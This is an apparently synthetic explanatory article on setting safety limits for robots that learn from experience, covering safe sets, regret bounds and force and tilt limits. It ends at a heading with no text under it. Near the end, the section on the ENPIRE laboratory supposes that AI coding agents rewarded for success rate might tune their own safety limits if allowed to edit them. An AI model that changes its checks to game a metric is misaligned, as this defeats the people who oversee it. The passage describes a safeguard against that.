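# Setting safety limits before data collection in robot learning

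## Why safety limits and training data each depend on the other

Robots that learn from experience gather much of their training data by trying movements and recording what happens. Many early movements are bad, so engineers set safety limits before the first trial. These limits are restrictions on the robot's states or actions, such as a speed cap, a workspace boundary or a maximum contact force. Where to set them depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond to its actions, which engineers usually know only in part. Much of the missing knowledge comes from running the robot.

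### A cart in front of a wall

For example, a cart rolling towards a wall 1 m ahead must stop before it touches the wall. Its builders know only that full braking slows it by somewhere between 2 and 6 m/s². A cart with speed v and constant braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so at 1 m from the wall its speed must stay below √(2a). That is 2 m/s with the weakest brakes and about 3.5 m/s with the strongest. At 3 m/s, the cart stops with 25 cm to spare if a is 6 m/s², but if a is 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 m and hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. The safe speed depends on a, and the way to find a is to drive the cart and brake it.

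The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that picks the next action from what the robot senses. For the cart, it chooses between driving, coasting and braking. The *dynamics* are the way distance and speed change in response to an action, and a is the unknown part of them. A *failure state* is one that must never occur, such as contact with the wall. The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the robot out of failure states indefinitely. For the cart, these are all combinations of distance d and speed v with v² < 2ad. A cart 10 cm from the wall at 3 m/s has not failed yet, but it is outside the safe set because even the strongest brakes would need 75 cm to stop it.

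Full braking is the cart's *fallback controller*, the cautious controller engineers rely on when they cannot trust the learning policy. *Safe exploration* means acting to gather new information while keeping every trial within the safety requirement.

The cart is an easy case. A test at 1 m/s ends within 25 cm even with the weakest brakes, and *a* can be calculated from the stopping distance. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) also has a braking example in which full braking is both safe and informative. If *a* is the same at every speed, one slow test is enough, but when brakes heat up or wheels slip, a slow stop is weak evidence about a fast one.

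Near the ground, the forces on a drone are highly non-linear, and standard models describe them poorly. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* that to collect data on fast landings, the drone has to land faster and faster without crashing.

### Three meanings of "safety limit"

People use the phrase "safety limit" for three different things, and the dependence on data differs between them.

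A safety limit can mean the definition of failure, which people choose. The cart's owners decided that any contact with the wall is unacceptable, though they could have tolerated a gentle bump. Liu and colleagues define a crash landing as one in which the drone's vertical speed at touchdown exceeds a limit. No experiment on the drone's aerodynamics could show that this limit is the right one.

It can also mean the edge of the safe set, which the dynamics determine and which often can't be detected from the current state. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state "supercritical" if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a damaging transition. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine, with fuel on a scale from 0 to 1. More fuel gives more power, but above 0.5 a damaging vibration in the combustion chamber, the "humming",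 multiplies at every step, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step. They count a transition as fatal if its reward falls below −1. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2, the reward is high, about 3.5. Yet even if the controller then cuts fuel as fast as it can, their equations give humming of 3.6, then 6.1, then 9.8, and the third step is fatal. The other available actions do no better.

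Finally, it can mean the threshold that the robot's software enforces at run time, which is an engineering decision. The software usually does this with a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead out of the safe set. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the filter accepts an action if a given backup policy can recover from the resulting state, and otherwise hands control to that policy. The engineer picks the backup policy, the number of steps to look ahead and any extra margin.

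An enforced threshold can rule out much of the true safe set. A cap just under 2 m/s at the 1 m mark suits the cart with the weakest brakes, but with the strongest brakes it forbids about 40% of the usable speed range. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports that filters built on human-designed constraints are usually too strict, sometimes so strict that the robot cannot do its task.

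The definition of failure mostly avoids this circular dependency. People can write it down before the robot moves, and any evidence they need, such as how hard a robot may press on a hand, need not come from the robot's own trials. In some cases, such as work described by Yang and colleagues, the robot has to learn the constraint itself from measurements. The safe set is always subject to the circular dependency because it depends on the robot's dynamics. The run-time threshold is too, because it is meant to keep the robot inside a safe set whose boundary is not yet known.

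### The circle in formal terms

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, give the problem a precise form. A function g marks the safe region in advance: a state x is acceptable when g(x) ≥ 0. For the cart, g could be the remaining distance to the wall minus a small margin. A parameter θ labels each control that the robot might run, for instance an approach speed together with a braking point. Wind, sensor noise or a slippery patch can change the outcome, so the state at time t is random, with a probability density p_θ(t, x). This density is what the robot has to learn. The safety level of control θ at time t is the probability that the state lies in the safe region:

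s(θ, t) = P(g(X_θ(t)) ≥ 0) = ∫ p_θ(t, x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≥ 0.

The robot may run a trial of length T only if s(θ, t) is at least 1 − ε at every moment t up to T, where ε is the risk that its operators tolerate. Because s is an integral of p_θ, checking this condition requires an estimate of p_θ, but estimating p_θ requires data from trials.

The requirement applies to each moment separately, so it is weaker than a requirement on the whole run. With ε = 0.1, a system can have a 90% chance of being in the safe region at each instant and still leave it at some point in more than a tenth of its runs. In their simulated experiments, Brogat-Motte and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and 0.3, values far too loose for a robot working beside a person. Safety limits and training data depend on each other in the same way for any value of ε.

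Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, have a version without probabilities. They begin with a set U₀ of all the dynamics that might be the true ones. After k observed trajectories, the set U_k contains only the candidates that agree with everything seen so far. A starting state is safe to try if the system would stay in the safety region, for the required number of steps, under every candidate in U_k:

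S_k = the intersection of S(f) over all f in U_k,

where S(f) is the set of starting states that are safe if f is the truth. For the cart, U₀ is the range of decelerations from 2 to 6 m/s², and the weakest candidate dictates what is allowed. If a slow test showed that a is at least 4, the permissible speed at 1 m would rise from 2 to about 2.8 m/s. Observations only ever remove candidates, so the set of permitted starting states never shrinks.

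All of this depends on U₀ containing the true dynamics. If the cart's brakes can slow it at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.2 m to stop from 1.9 m/s, and the calculation that approved the trial was valid but started from a false assumption. However, an engineer who rules out no dynamics cannot approve any trial because, as Ahmadi and colleagues observe, for any starting state some imaginable dynamics would quickly carry the system out of the safe region. Brogat-Motte and colleagues likewise need at least one control that is safe from the outset.

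Saligrama stresses that the evidence justifying a risky action must come before the action. A cart that first tests its brakes at 3 m/s, 1 m from a wall, will produce a good measurement, but too late to prevent a crash if the brakes are too weak.

### Why simulation hides the problem

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to collect more of it. To find better behaviour, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and classical methods pick some of these actions at random. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, notes that such random exploration is not guaranteed to be safe.

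That hardly matters in a simulator. When the simulated cart hits the wall, the program puts it back at the start, and the crash adds a data point, often an informative one. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that a simulated system can return to its starting condition from any state with almost no effort, while a real one may need manual work and may be recoverable only from some states.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated robots with a recovery controller that intervenes to prevent falls. Even with a 97% catch rate, training included about 9,600 falls. These required no repairs because every experiment ran in simulation, but few laboratories could repair a physical robot that often. The paper leaves the move to hardware for future work.

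Many methods aim roughly for a safe finished policy, which leaves the robot at risk during training. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot violates a constraint, or they cap the expected total of violations. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, places these methods at the lowest of three safety levels, where the method encourages the robot to respect its constraints without guaranteeing that it will. If the penalty for hitting the wall is the cart's only source of information about the wall, the policy learns to brake earlier by hitting it. Even if the final policy is excellent, the cart will have been wrecked several times during training.

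Yang and colleagues therefore require every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the final one. They also assume that nobody can end a trial just before something goes wrong, which is realistic for machines with momentum. An emergency stop does not make the cart safe at 3 m/s, because it relies on the same brakes whose strength is uncertain.

### From dual control to safe exploration

Control engineers met a milder form of the problem decades before robots trained neural networks. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced dual control, in which one controller has two jobs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes them as probing, which improves the engineer's model of the system, and caution, which keeps the control action stable while the model is still uncertain. Too much probing leads to poor control, and too much caution leads to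 poor learning. This problem is milder because a trade-off allows a bad outcome when the expected benefit is large enough, whereas a rule that the cart must never touch the wall allows no exceptions.

In 1996 Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* brought the cautious half of dual control into reinforcement learning. Schneider argued that a wrong model may do no harm in a simulated system, whereas physical systems have catastrophic states that they must avoid even while learning. In a simulated demonstration, a cart balancing a pole had to travel 17 units to a target as fast as possible without dropping the pole. A planner that treated its learned model as correct failed from that distance because its planned route strayed far from the data, into a region where the model was wrong. A second planner used the same 50 data points but allowed for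 the model's uncertainty. On its first trial it finished slowly but kept the pole within 0.13 radians of upright. It never dropped the pole in three trials, and as it added the data from each run and planned again, its control cost fell from 12,393 to 7,114 and then to 6,270.

Hans and colleagues then defined safe exploration as a distinct problem in reinforcement learning. Their scheme needs a safe starting state, a backup policy that leads back to familiar states, and a "safety function" that estimates how dangerous each action is before it is taken. They concede that engineers can hardly specify this function in advance and have to learn it from exploration data, so even the first formulation needed exploration data to make exploration safe. By Brunke and colleagues' count, the literature on safe reinforcement learning has since grown from tens of publications to over a thousand.

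### Two families of answers

One family of methods starts with conservative limits and widens them. At first, the robot works only where it would be safe under every plausible version of the dynamics. Data from that region improve the model, so a larger region can be shown to be safe, and the robot moves into it. The algorithm of Brogat-Motte and colleagues works this way. Yang and colleagues describe the process as a search for an equilibrium, where the region can grow no further because the data inside it can no longer improve the model. This approach makes use of the mutual dependence of limits and data, but it can be slow, and nothing ensures that the region at equilibrium is large enough for the task. Some engineers use fixed rules instead. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, protects its robot during training with geometric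 rules of thumb.

The other family learns about danger first in a setting where failure does little harm, then applies that knowledge to the real robot. The setting may be a simulator or a body of *offline data*, meaning records that people, other controllers or past incidents produced before the learning run. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) fits a simple model to past trajectories and uses it to correct each action that the policy proposes, so the robot starts its own learning with a safety layer. Safety then depends on how well the simulator or data represents the real robot's conditions. Simulators seldom reproduce complex physics exactly, and logs from careful operators contain few of the near-failures that would show where safe operation ends. Logs of arbitrary actions cover more, but someone must first run those actions on a robot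 or in a simulator.

The two approaches are easy to combine, and Yang and colleagues explain that they often must be, because a policy trained offline still faces uncertainty outside its known safe region once engineers fine-tune it on the real machine.

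## What a robot cannot learn while staying safe

Before the first trial, engineers can check whether safe experiments could ever give them the information they need. For some robots, safe experiments cannot provide it, however long they run and however good the learning algorithm is. Finding this out early is useful because the solution is usually a different sensor, a different experiment or a less ambitious goal.

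### Why safe learning needs a known safe start

Suppose a gripper has squeezed a new kind of jar with forces of up to 10 newtons, and no jar has broken. Two models of the jar fit these records equally well. In one, the glass holds at 11 newtons, and in the other it cracks. A learning rule relies only on past data, which are the same in both cases, so it must treat both cases alike. If it tries 11 newtons, it breaks the jar in one of them. Repeating the gentler squeezes cannot show which model is right, because both models predict the same results for those forces.

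The problem is worst before the first trial, when there are no records. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) analyzes it for one of the simplest moving systems. If the system's position is x and the command is u, its next position is ax + bu plus random noise, and it has to stay between two limits. When a and b could be any numbers, no command is safe for all of them, because for any command given at a position other than 0, a large enough value of a would push the system past a limit.

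Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that engineers know a range for each number and one controller that keeps the system inside its limits with a small margin. A range alone may be too wide to guarantee safety. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, the system is at 1, b is 1 and a could be anything from 0 to 3. The possible next positions then span 3 units for any command, but the safe zone is only 2 units wide, so no command is guaranteed to keep the system within the limits. As far as Schiffer and Janson know, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information safe learning requires.

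Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method requires only one safe control to begin, though a larger initial set speeds up exploration. It also requires one control that leaves the robot where someone can reset it, and an upper bound on how sharply safety can change from one control to the next. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) similarly assumes a safe baseline policy to start from.

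*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the safety an algorithm can guarantee during learning depends on what engineers know beforehand. If they know a specific strictly safe policy, one algorithm keeps violations at zero with high probability, and the reward it loses grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. If they know only that such a policy exists, another algorithm can keep the total violation below a fixed bound, but not at zero.

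### What safe data can show about untried actions

A robot that starts safely collects data only from inside its current limits, but it needs to know what would happen outside them. Yang and colleagues prove that the permitted region cannot grow unless data from inside it change the model's predictions for actions outside it. This requires some assumption of continuity, meaning that a small change in the state or action can change the result only by a limited amount.

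Suppose the cart's brakes weaken with speed, and a test at 1 m/s measured a deceleration of 4 m/s². If engineers know nothing else, the brakes might fail completely at 1.1 m/s, so no faster test is safe. If they know the deceleration falls by at most 0.5 m/s² for each extra 1 m/s, then the deceleration at 2 m/s is at least 3.5 m/s². The cart can stop from that speed within 58 cm, so a test 1 m from the wall is safe. A test at 3 m/s is not yet safe, because the cart might need 1.5 m to stop.

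The assumed rate of change is itself prior knowledge. If engineers set it too high, the robot explores less than it could. If they set it too low, they may rule out the true dynamics and approve a dangerous trial.

Even with a correct rate, exploration may fail to cover the whole true safe set. Yang and colleagues add that it is likely to miss a safe region that is not connected to the starting one. For example, a two-wheeled robot may be safe on its stand and at speed, but not at the low speeds in between. To learn about riding at speed, it would need a second safe starting point at speed.

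### Evidence has to come before commitment

Saligrama shows how to calculate whether safe experiments are informative enough. The learning rule must be safe, meaning that the probability of any violation during the whole run stays below a small number η whichever plausible model is true. The robot may still change its behaviour as data arrive, as long as the rule meets this condition.

The next step is to pick a target model, under which bold actions are safe and worthwhile, and an alternative model, under which they are dangerous. *Commitment* is the first action after which the robot can no longer stay safe under the alternative. For the cart, the target could be strong brakes (6 m/s²) and the alternative weak ones (2 m/s²). A cart travelling at 3 m/s commits when it passes the point 2.25 m from the wall without braking. It can still stop in time if its brakes are strong, but not if they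 are weak.

*Precommitment information* is the evidence that the robot can collect before it commits, which excludes anything it observes as a result of the committing action. Saligrama measures evidence in nats. An observation worth n nats multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by roughly eⁿ, so 1 nat multiplies them by about 2.7 and 7 nats by about 1,100. Because the robot may commit with probability at most η if the alternative is true, it needs about log(1/η) nats before it can commit reliably when the target is true.

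If a robot cannot safely collect the data that would show which model is true, it has to stay cautious most of the time and gives up reward. *Regret* is the reward it loses compared with a safe controller that knew the true model from the start. If regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, the robot keeps losing about the same amount of reward per round on average. If regret grows more slowly, that average loss shrinks towards zero.

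### A device that can use up its safety margin

Saligrama's main example is a device with a limited safety margin, such as a motor that can absorb only so much heat. In each round the controller picks a command u between 0 and some maximum and earns a reward of u. The command reduces the margin by θu², and the margin must never fall below zero. The controller cannot observe the margin, and its sensor reads θu plus noise.

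A healthy device has θ = 0, so commands do not reduce its margin. Suppose a worn device has θ = 1, the initial margin is 4, the noise has variance 1, the maximum command is 1 and the run lasts 1,000 rounds. The permitted risk η is 1/1,000², or one in a million.

A controller told that the device is healthy would use full power in every round and earn a reward of 1,000. A controller that has to protect a worn device can use a total of only 4 units of u². It earns the most, about 63, by spreading them evenly, with u at about 0.063 in every command. The difference is about 937. To earn any of that difference, the learner has to commit, which here means giving the first command that would push a worn device's margin below zero.

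Each command u provides u²/2 nats of evidence about whether the device is worn. Before commitment, the sum of u² cannot exceed 4, so the total evidence cannot exceed 2 nats. Weak commands yield as much evidence per unit of margin as strong ones, so neither probing gently nor running longer raises this limit.

Two nats correspond to odds of about 7 to 1. Saligrama's simplest formula for the minimum regret stays positive until the evidence reaches about 2 log T − log 2, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds that is 13.1 nats, or odds of about 500,000 to 1. With only 2 nats available, the formula gives

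minimum regret ≈ 937 × (½e⁻² − 0.000001) ≈ 63 units,

which is about 6.8% of the gap. (The cautious controller's reward is also about 63 units, but that is a coincidence.)

The simple formula greatly understates the loss. With the same numbers, the exact version of the theorem gives a loss of at least 82% of the gap, or about 769 units. If the permitted risk is zero, the learner loses the whole gap. The loss is so large because the controller gets too few readings to reliably tell a worn device from a healthy one. Four commands at full strength use up a worn device's margin. The average of the four readings should be near 1 for a worn device and near 0 for a healthy one, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two cases are two standard deviations apart. To mistake a worn device for a healthy one only once in a million times, the controller has to set its threshold almost five standard deviations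 below the worn average. It would then clear about 3 in 1,000 healthy devices.

Saligrama proves that in a more realistic control problem, regret also grows in proportion to the length of the run. The controller in this problem regulates a system through two channels and is not told which one drains a hidden margin.

A better estimator cannot solve this problem because the evidence it would need does not exist, but a different device or sensor can. If the margin refills by 0.05 per round, the controller can keep using it, and after about 470 rounds the available evidence reaches 13.8 nats, the threshold at which Saligrama's example controller commits in a run of this length. If a sensor measures the remaining margin directly, the controller can use 1 unit and then rest. The sensor then reads about 3 on a worn device and about 4 on a healthy one. Each reading adds half a nat, so about 28 readings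 are enough to reach the threshold.

A controller can also benefit from ruling out some possibilities, even if it can't identify the right one. In one of Saligrama's simulations, a disturbance affects one of eight locations, and the controller has 36 safe rounds in which to inspect them one at a time. It then protects every location it has not ruled out, and its reward falls with each additional location it protects. It protected 3.6 locations on average, and in 100,000 trials it never left out the affected one. The controller recovered about 28% of the gap in reward between protecting all eight locations and knowing the right one.

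### When the cautious action is also informative

Learning goes much better in Saligrama's braking example, where full braking is both safe and informative. A vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall, with its approach speed as the reward. On each run, it chooses that speed using a pessimistic estimate of its braking strength, brakes fully, gets a noisy measurement of the deceleration, and returns to the start. No run uses up anything that later runs need, so the measurements keep accumulating.

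Regret then grows at most as √(T log T), where T is the number of runs. Increasing the runs from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies this bound by only about 13, so the bound on average loss per run shrinks. A vehicle that always assumed the weakest brakes would lose the same amount on every run.

The vehicle needs a pessimistic estimate to avoid collisions. If it relied on its best estimate instead, that estimate would be too high half the time, and each run would have a 50% chance of ending in the wall. More data would make the collisions gentler but no less frequent. By the 11th run, the chance of at least one collision would be 82%. With the pessimistic rule, the vehicle had no collisions in 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs each.

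This good result covers a narrow case in which there is one unknown number, engineers know which direction is cautious, and the vehicle can return to the same starting point after every run. Saligrama also warns that a robot with plenty of evidence can still fail, because it may have no safe way to move from the experiment to the behaviour that the evidence supports.

Safety limits can sometimes help a robot learn. In Schiffer and Janson's system, a controller that always sets the command to a fixed multiple of the position cannot estimate a and b separately, because the position and the command always change together. Staying safe near a limit requires departing from that multiple, and these departures make it possible to estimate the two numbers separately. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration", and it requires noise large enough to carry the system from one limit to the other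 fairly regularly.

When the noise is that large, they prove that regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), where T is the number of steps. Without this condition, their guarantee is roughly T^(2/3), and the algorithm starts with a long phase of adding random noise to a safe controller's commands. Over a million steps, T^(1/2) is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

For a new robot, engineers can ask how much the safest informative action reduces the safety margin. If the robot can repeat the action indefinitely, as with braking, evidence will accumulate. If each repetition permanently uses up part of the margin, engineers should first calculate how much evidence the robot can gather before the margin runs out.

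### Which failures a robot without a model has to learn about

These calculations assume a model with a few unknown numbers. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) consider a robot that has no model and must learn from experience which actions lead to failure. They ask which of the dangerous actions it needs to identify.

Their answer depends on the robot's nominal policy, which is what it would do without the constraint. The constraint replaces each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Suppose the nominal policy grips a cup with 10 newtons, but the cup breaks above 8 newtons and slips below 3. The closest safe grip is 8 newtons. If the learned constraint wrongly permits 9 newtons, the robot will choose 9 and break the cup. If it wrongly permits 15 newtons or 1 newton, the error has no effect, because 8 is closer to 10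 and the robot still chooses 8.

Massiani and colleagues define the *critical set* as every action that leads to failure and is at least as close to the nominal action as the best safe action is. For the cup, these are the forces above 8 and up to 12 newtons. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint that permits the best safe action produces the best safe behaviour if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

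Massiani and colleagues say that engineers need not always estimate safe sets conservatively. When a constraint serves one particular policy, it can allow many dangerous actions and still work, because the robot never chooses them. They accept, however, that an estimate keeps its guarantees only if it is smaller than the true safe set, which is the usual practice.

The robot therefore also does not have to seek out every kind of failure. If it follows the nominal policy, corrected by its current constraint, it will keep encountering the part of the critical set that the constraint does not yet exclude. In a simulation of a simple hovering craft with one state variable, this approach took 196 samples over 20 episodes and caused four failures, the last in episode 15. The learned policy differed from the best safe one by an average of 2% of the action range, although the constraint still excluded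 43% of the safe state-action pairs. When the nominal policy picked actions at random, every dangerous action was critical, and the robot had to learn almost the whole boundary.

The theorem applies to a constraint that the robot has finished learning, so it does not rule out failures during learning. It also assumes that the nominal policy stays the same. If later training changed the policy to apply 15 newtons, a constraint that wrongly permitted 15 would let the gripper break the cup. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical set changes with the policy and leave open how much extra data this requires.

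### What a budget of violations makes possible

A controller can learn more if some violations are acceptable. With the worn device, each unit of margin overdrawn adds half a nat of evidence. If overdrawing the margin only caused some extra wear, the controller could give 28 commands at full strength, 24 of them beyond the worn device's margin, and have 14 nats after 28 rounds. It cannot do this if overdrawing the margin burns out the motor. Saligrama's lower bound does not apply to rules that cap total violation, because such rules may allow the experiments that strict safety forbids.

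Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, calculate how much such a budget helps. In their main example, doctors choose a mixture of drugs in each round and take noisy measurements of its benefit and side effects, both of which are unknown linear functions of the doses. Over all rounds, the researchers add up the benefit lost compared with the best safe mixture and, separately, the amount by which side effects exceed their limits. A very mild mixture in one round does not offset a harmful one in another.

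Strict methods choose only mixtures that are safe under every plausible model. They need an initial region of safe mixtures, and their bound on lost benefit grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds. The bound is worse when that region is smaller. Chen and colleagues consider every mixture that *could* be safe given the data so far and pick the one that looks most promising. Their method needs no initial safe region. Its lost benefit grows only as log² T, but its total safety violation grows roughly as √T. If the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to a million, √T becomes ten times as large and log² T only 2.25 times as large.

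The violations are mostly small. If Chen and colleagues ignore any excess below a fixed tolerance, the total violation also grows only as log² T. They also prove that no method that has to learn an unknown limit can keep both the lost benefit and the total violation, with small excesses included, below the order of √T on every problem.

They justify the budget by arguing that many limits are less strict than they appear, because side effects get worse gradually and engineers often choose components with a wide factor of safety. This could apply to a robot's motor temperature or the force it exerts on a sturdy workpiece, but not to a fall from a height or a collision with a person, where a single violation may be catastrophic.

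Some methods count unsafe actions instead of adding up how far each one goes past a limit. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), a learner chooses among several machines, each of which is safe if its average reward is above a set level. The learner needs only a finite number of unsafe trials to discard all the unsafe machines, whereas to find the single best machine it has to keep trying inferior ones forever, though less and less often.

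*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends this idea to systems whose state changes over time, where an action may not prove unsafe until several steps later. The longer that delay, the more unsafe events may occur before the learner identifies the cause. In the simpler problem with machines, the learner can reduce the number of unsafe trials by discarding suspicious machines sooner, but it will also discard more safe ones.

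## Choosing the limits that people must set in advance

Before a robot's first trial, engineers have to turn general safety goals into limits that software can check. They name the harms they want to prevent, find a measurable quantity for each one, set a limit on that quantity, and decide whether the robot may ever exceed it. Physics and injury data determine some of these choices, and the rest depend on how much risk people will accept.

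### Naming the harms

A robot arm learning to empty a dishwasher in a kitchen that people also use could hit someone, cut someone with a knife, break plates or damage its own gears. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted and do not specify them. Past records are a poor substitute for written constraints, because they are likely to contain very few violations. If people have always kept the arm away from the wine glasses, its logs contain no broken glass and do not show whether the glasses were off limits or just never in the way.

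Learning also creates harms that a finished program would not. Many algorithms explore by adding random noise to the robot's commands. Drawing on several years of experiments at Google, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) warn in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that noise which changes independently from one moment to the next makes a robot jerk, which can damage its gearbox and motors. An arm may therefore need a limit on jerkiness that applies only while it learns.

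The harms also differ in severity. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, grades physical consequences and puts severe injury and death in the top grade, S5. The grade below, S4, covers lesser injuries and damage, as well as any breach of the preset safety limits, even if nobody gets hurt. This rule is sensible for a learning robot, because an arm that swings through an empty part of the kitchen may repeat the movement when someone is standing there.

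### Workspace, speed, force and tilt

A workspace boundary is usually the easiest limit to set. Ibarz and colleagues describe software for robots that pick objects out of a bin. The software has a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings, and it rejects any action that would take the arm outside the space above the bin.

People can measure where the walls and cupboards are and calculate how much margin the robot needs. If an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 5 cm before it starts to brake and about 6 cm while braking, so the boundary must be at least 11 cm from the cupboard. People must also judge how much of the kitchen to give up to the robot. A small workspace can create more work for them. In one walking experiment that Ibarz and colleagues describe, someone had to bring the robot back to the start each time it reached the end of a 5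 m area. The researchers stopped after fewer than 1,000 trials because their backs hurt.

A geometric model leaves out whatever nobody has modelled, such as a hand that reaches into the dishwasher. Engineers therefore limit speed and force as well, and physics links the two. Suppose a moving part with mass m hits a hand that is resting on a table. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k and the motors stop pushing, all the energy of motion goes into the spring:

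½mv² = F²/(2k), so the peak force is F = v√(mk).

With a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, an impact at 1 m/s produces a force of about 316 N. To keep the force below 150 N, the arm must move slower than 0.47 m/s.

Engineers can use data on people to set the permitted force. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a space with workers, lists separate force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. Engineers still have to judge which body parts the arm could hit, whether children use the room, and whether the limit should prevent pain as well as injury. They also need to know what the arm is holding, because a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can be dangerous from the tip of a knife, which concentrates it on a tiny area.

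Torque limits are convenient because many robots can measure or control torque at each joint, and the manufacturer's ratings show how much the gears can bear. However, the contact force that a torque limit allows depends on the distance from the joint. With a limit of 30 N·m, a joint can press with 60 N at a point 50 cm away, but with 300 N at a point 10 cm away. A limit that suits contact with the gripper may therefore be far too high for a person's fingers caught near the joint.

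A force sensor at the wrist can also stop the arm on impact, in which case the learning data simply show an action that had less effect than usual. Ibarz and colleagues consider this sensor, together with workspace and speed limits, adequate for simple tasks in which the robot moves slowly enough that momentum matters little.

For walking robots, the main harm is a fall, which engineers cannot express as a distance from a wall. In Google's locomotion projects, Ibarz and colleagues instead limited the body's roll (tilt to the side) and pitch (tilt forwards or backwards), which they call a rough measure of balance. A robot that stays within suitable limits throughout training does not fall over, but they found that overly strict limits restrict exploration and can slow learning.

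A rigid robot with its feet 30 cm apart and its centre of mass 30 cm above the ground tips over sideways at about 27°, where its centre of mass passes over one foot. This angle is a starting point for choosing a tilt limit, but it ignores movement. A robot that is already rotating can fall from a smaller angle, and one that steps quickly can recover from a larger one. A 10° limit would leave a wide margin, but it would also stop the robot from learning to climb a 15° slope with its body parallel to the ground. Engineers have to decide whether that skill is worth the extra risk of falls.

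### Hard limits and cumulative costs

The same number can serve as a hard limit, which the robot must never exceed, or as the basis of a cost that it may incur up to some total. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write the second version as a constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm looks for the policy π that solves

maximize R(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ V_k for every constraint k.

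R(π) is the total reward of policy π, C_k(π) is its cost under constraint k, and V_k is the highest cost that people will allow. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the cost can be a total for the task, an average, or a sum that gives later costs less weight.

The choice matters because a limit on the average can still allow a dangerous trial. Suppose the arm's peak force may exceed 50 N by an average of 1 N per trial, with trials below 50 N counted as zero. If 99 trials stay below 50 N and the 100th reaches 150 N, the average excess is exactly 1 N, so the policy meets the constraint. A 150 N peak may be acceptable when the arm is pressing plates into a rack, but not when it is pressing on a person's hand.

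Setting V_k to zero makes the constraint a hard limit in theory, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But the robot may still exceed the limit during training if the algorithm is designed only to make the final policy safe.

The Google tilt limits used the constrained form. Ibarz and colleagues prefer it to subtracting a penalty from the reward, because the size of a penalty needs careful tuning. When the robot is within its tilt limits, the constraint does not affect what the robot learns.

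If nobody can say how much violation is acceptable, engineers can use a variant called a budgeted Markov decision process to learn a policy for each possible value of V_k, and people can then compare the results. The owner of the dishwasher robot could choose between a fast policy that breaks a plate every month and a slow one that breaks a plate every year. This method cannot supply the limits for the first trial, because the comparison requires data or a simulator.

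Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also recommend counting violations of each constraint separately. If engineers looked only at the total, a decrease in broken plates could hide an increase in collisions with people.

### ENPIRE's fixed limits and unattended robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses hard limits in a laboratory where AI coding agents improve robot policies largely on their own. Robots at eight two-arm stations practise tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes, fitting graphics cards into sockets and cutting zip ties. The agents read the results, rewrite the training code and try again.

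The software restricts the robot's joint positions and how it may move. The permitted region is large enough for the task. If the robot leaves it, the trial ends immediately and counts as a failure, and an automatic routine resets the scene. The limit protects the equipment and gives the learning algorithm a clear signal.

The limit has to be set some distance short of the point where damage would begin, because the arm needs room to stop. ENPIRE's policies choose an action 30 times a second, so an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels almost 2 cm between choices. The reset is also a movement, so it has to be safe from wherever the trial ended.

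In a first stage, the agents write the code for the limits, resets and success checks, and people assess it. The interface is then fixed. This is a good precaution because the agents' goal is to raise the success rate, and they can change almost everything else about training. If they could also edit the limits, they might tune them too.

A separate limit caps each gripper's force. The gripper closes until it reaches a set torque rather than a set finger position, so it stalls on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something. Xiao and colleagues consider this cap essential because nobody is there to intervene.

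### Limits that depend on meaning

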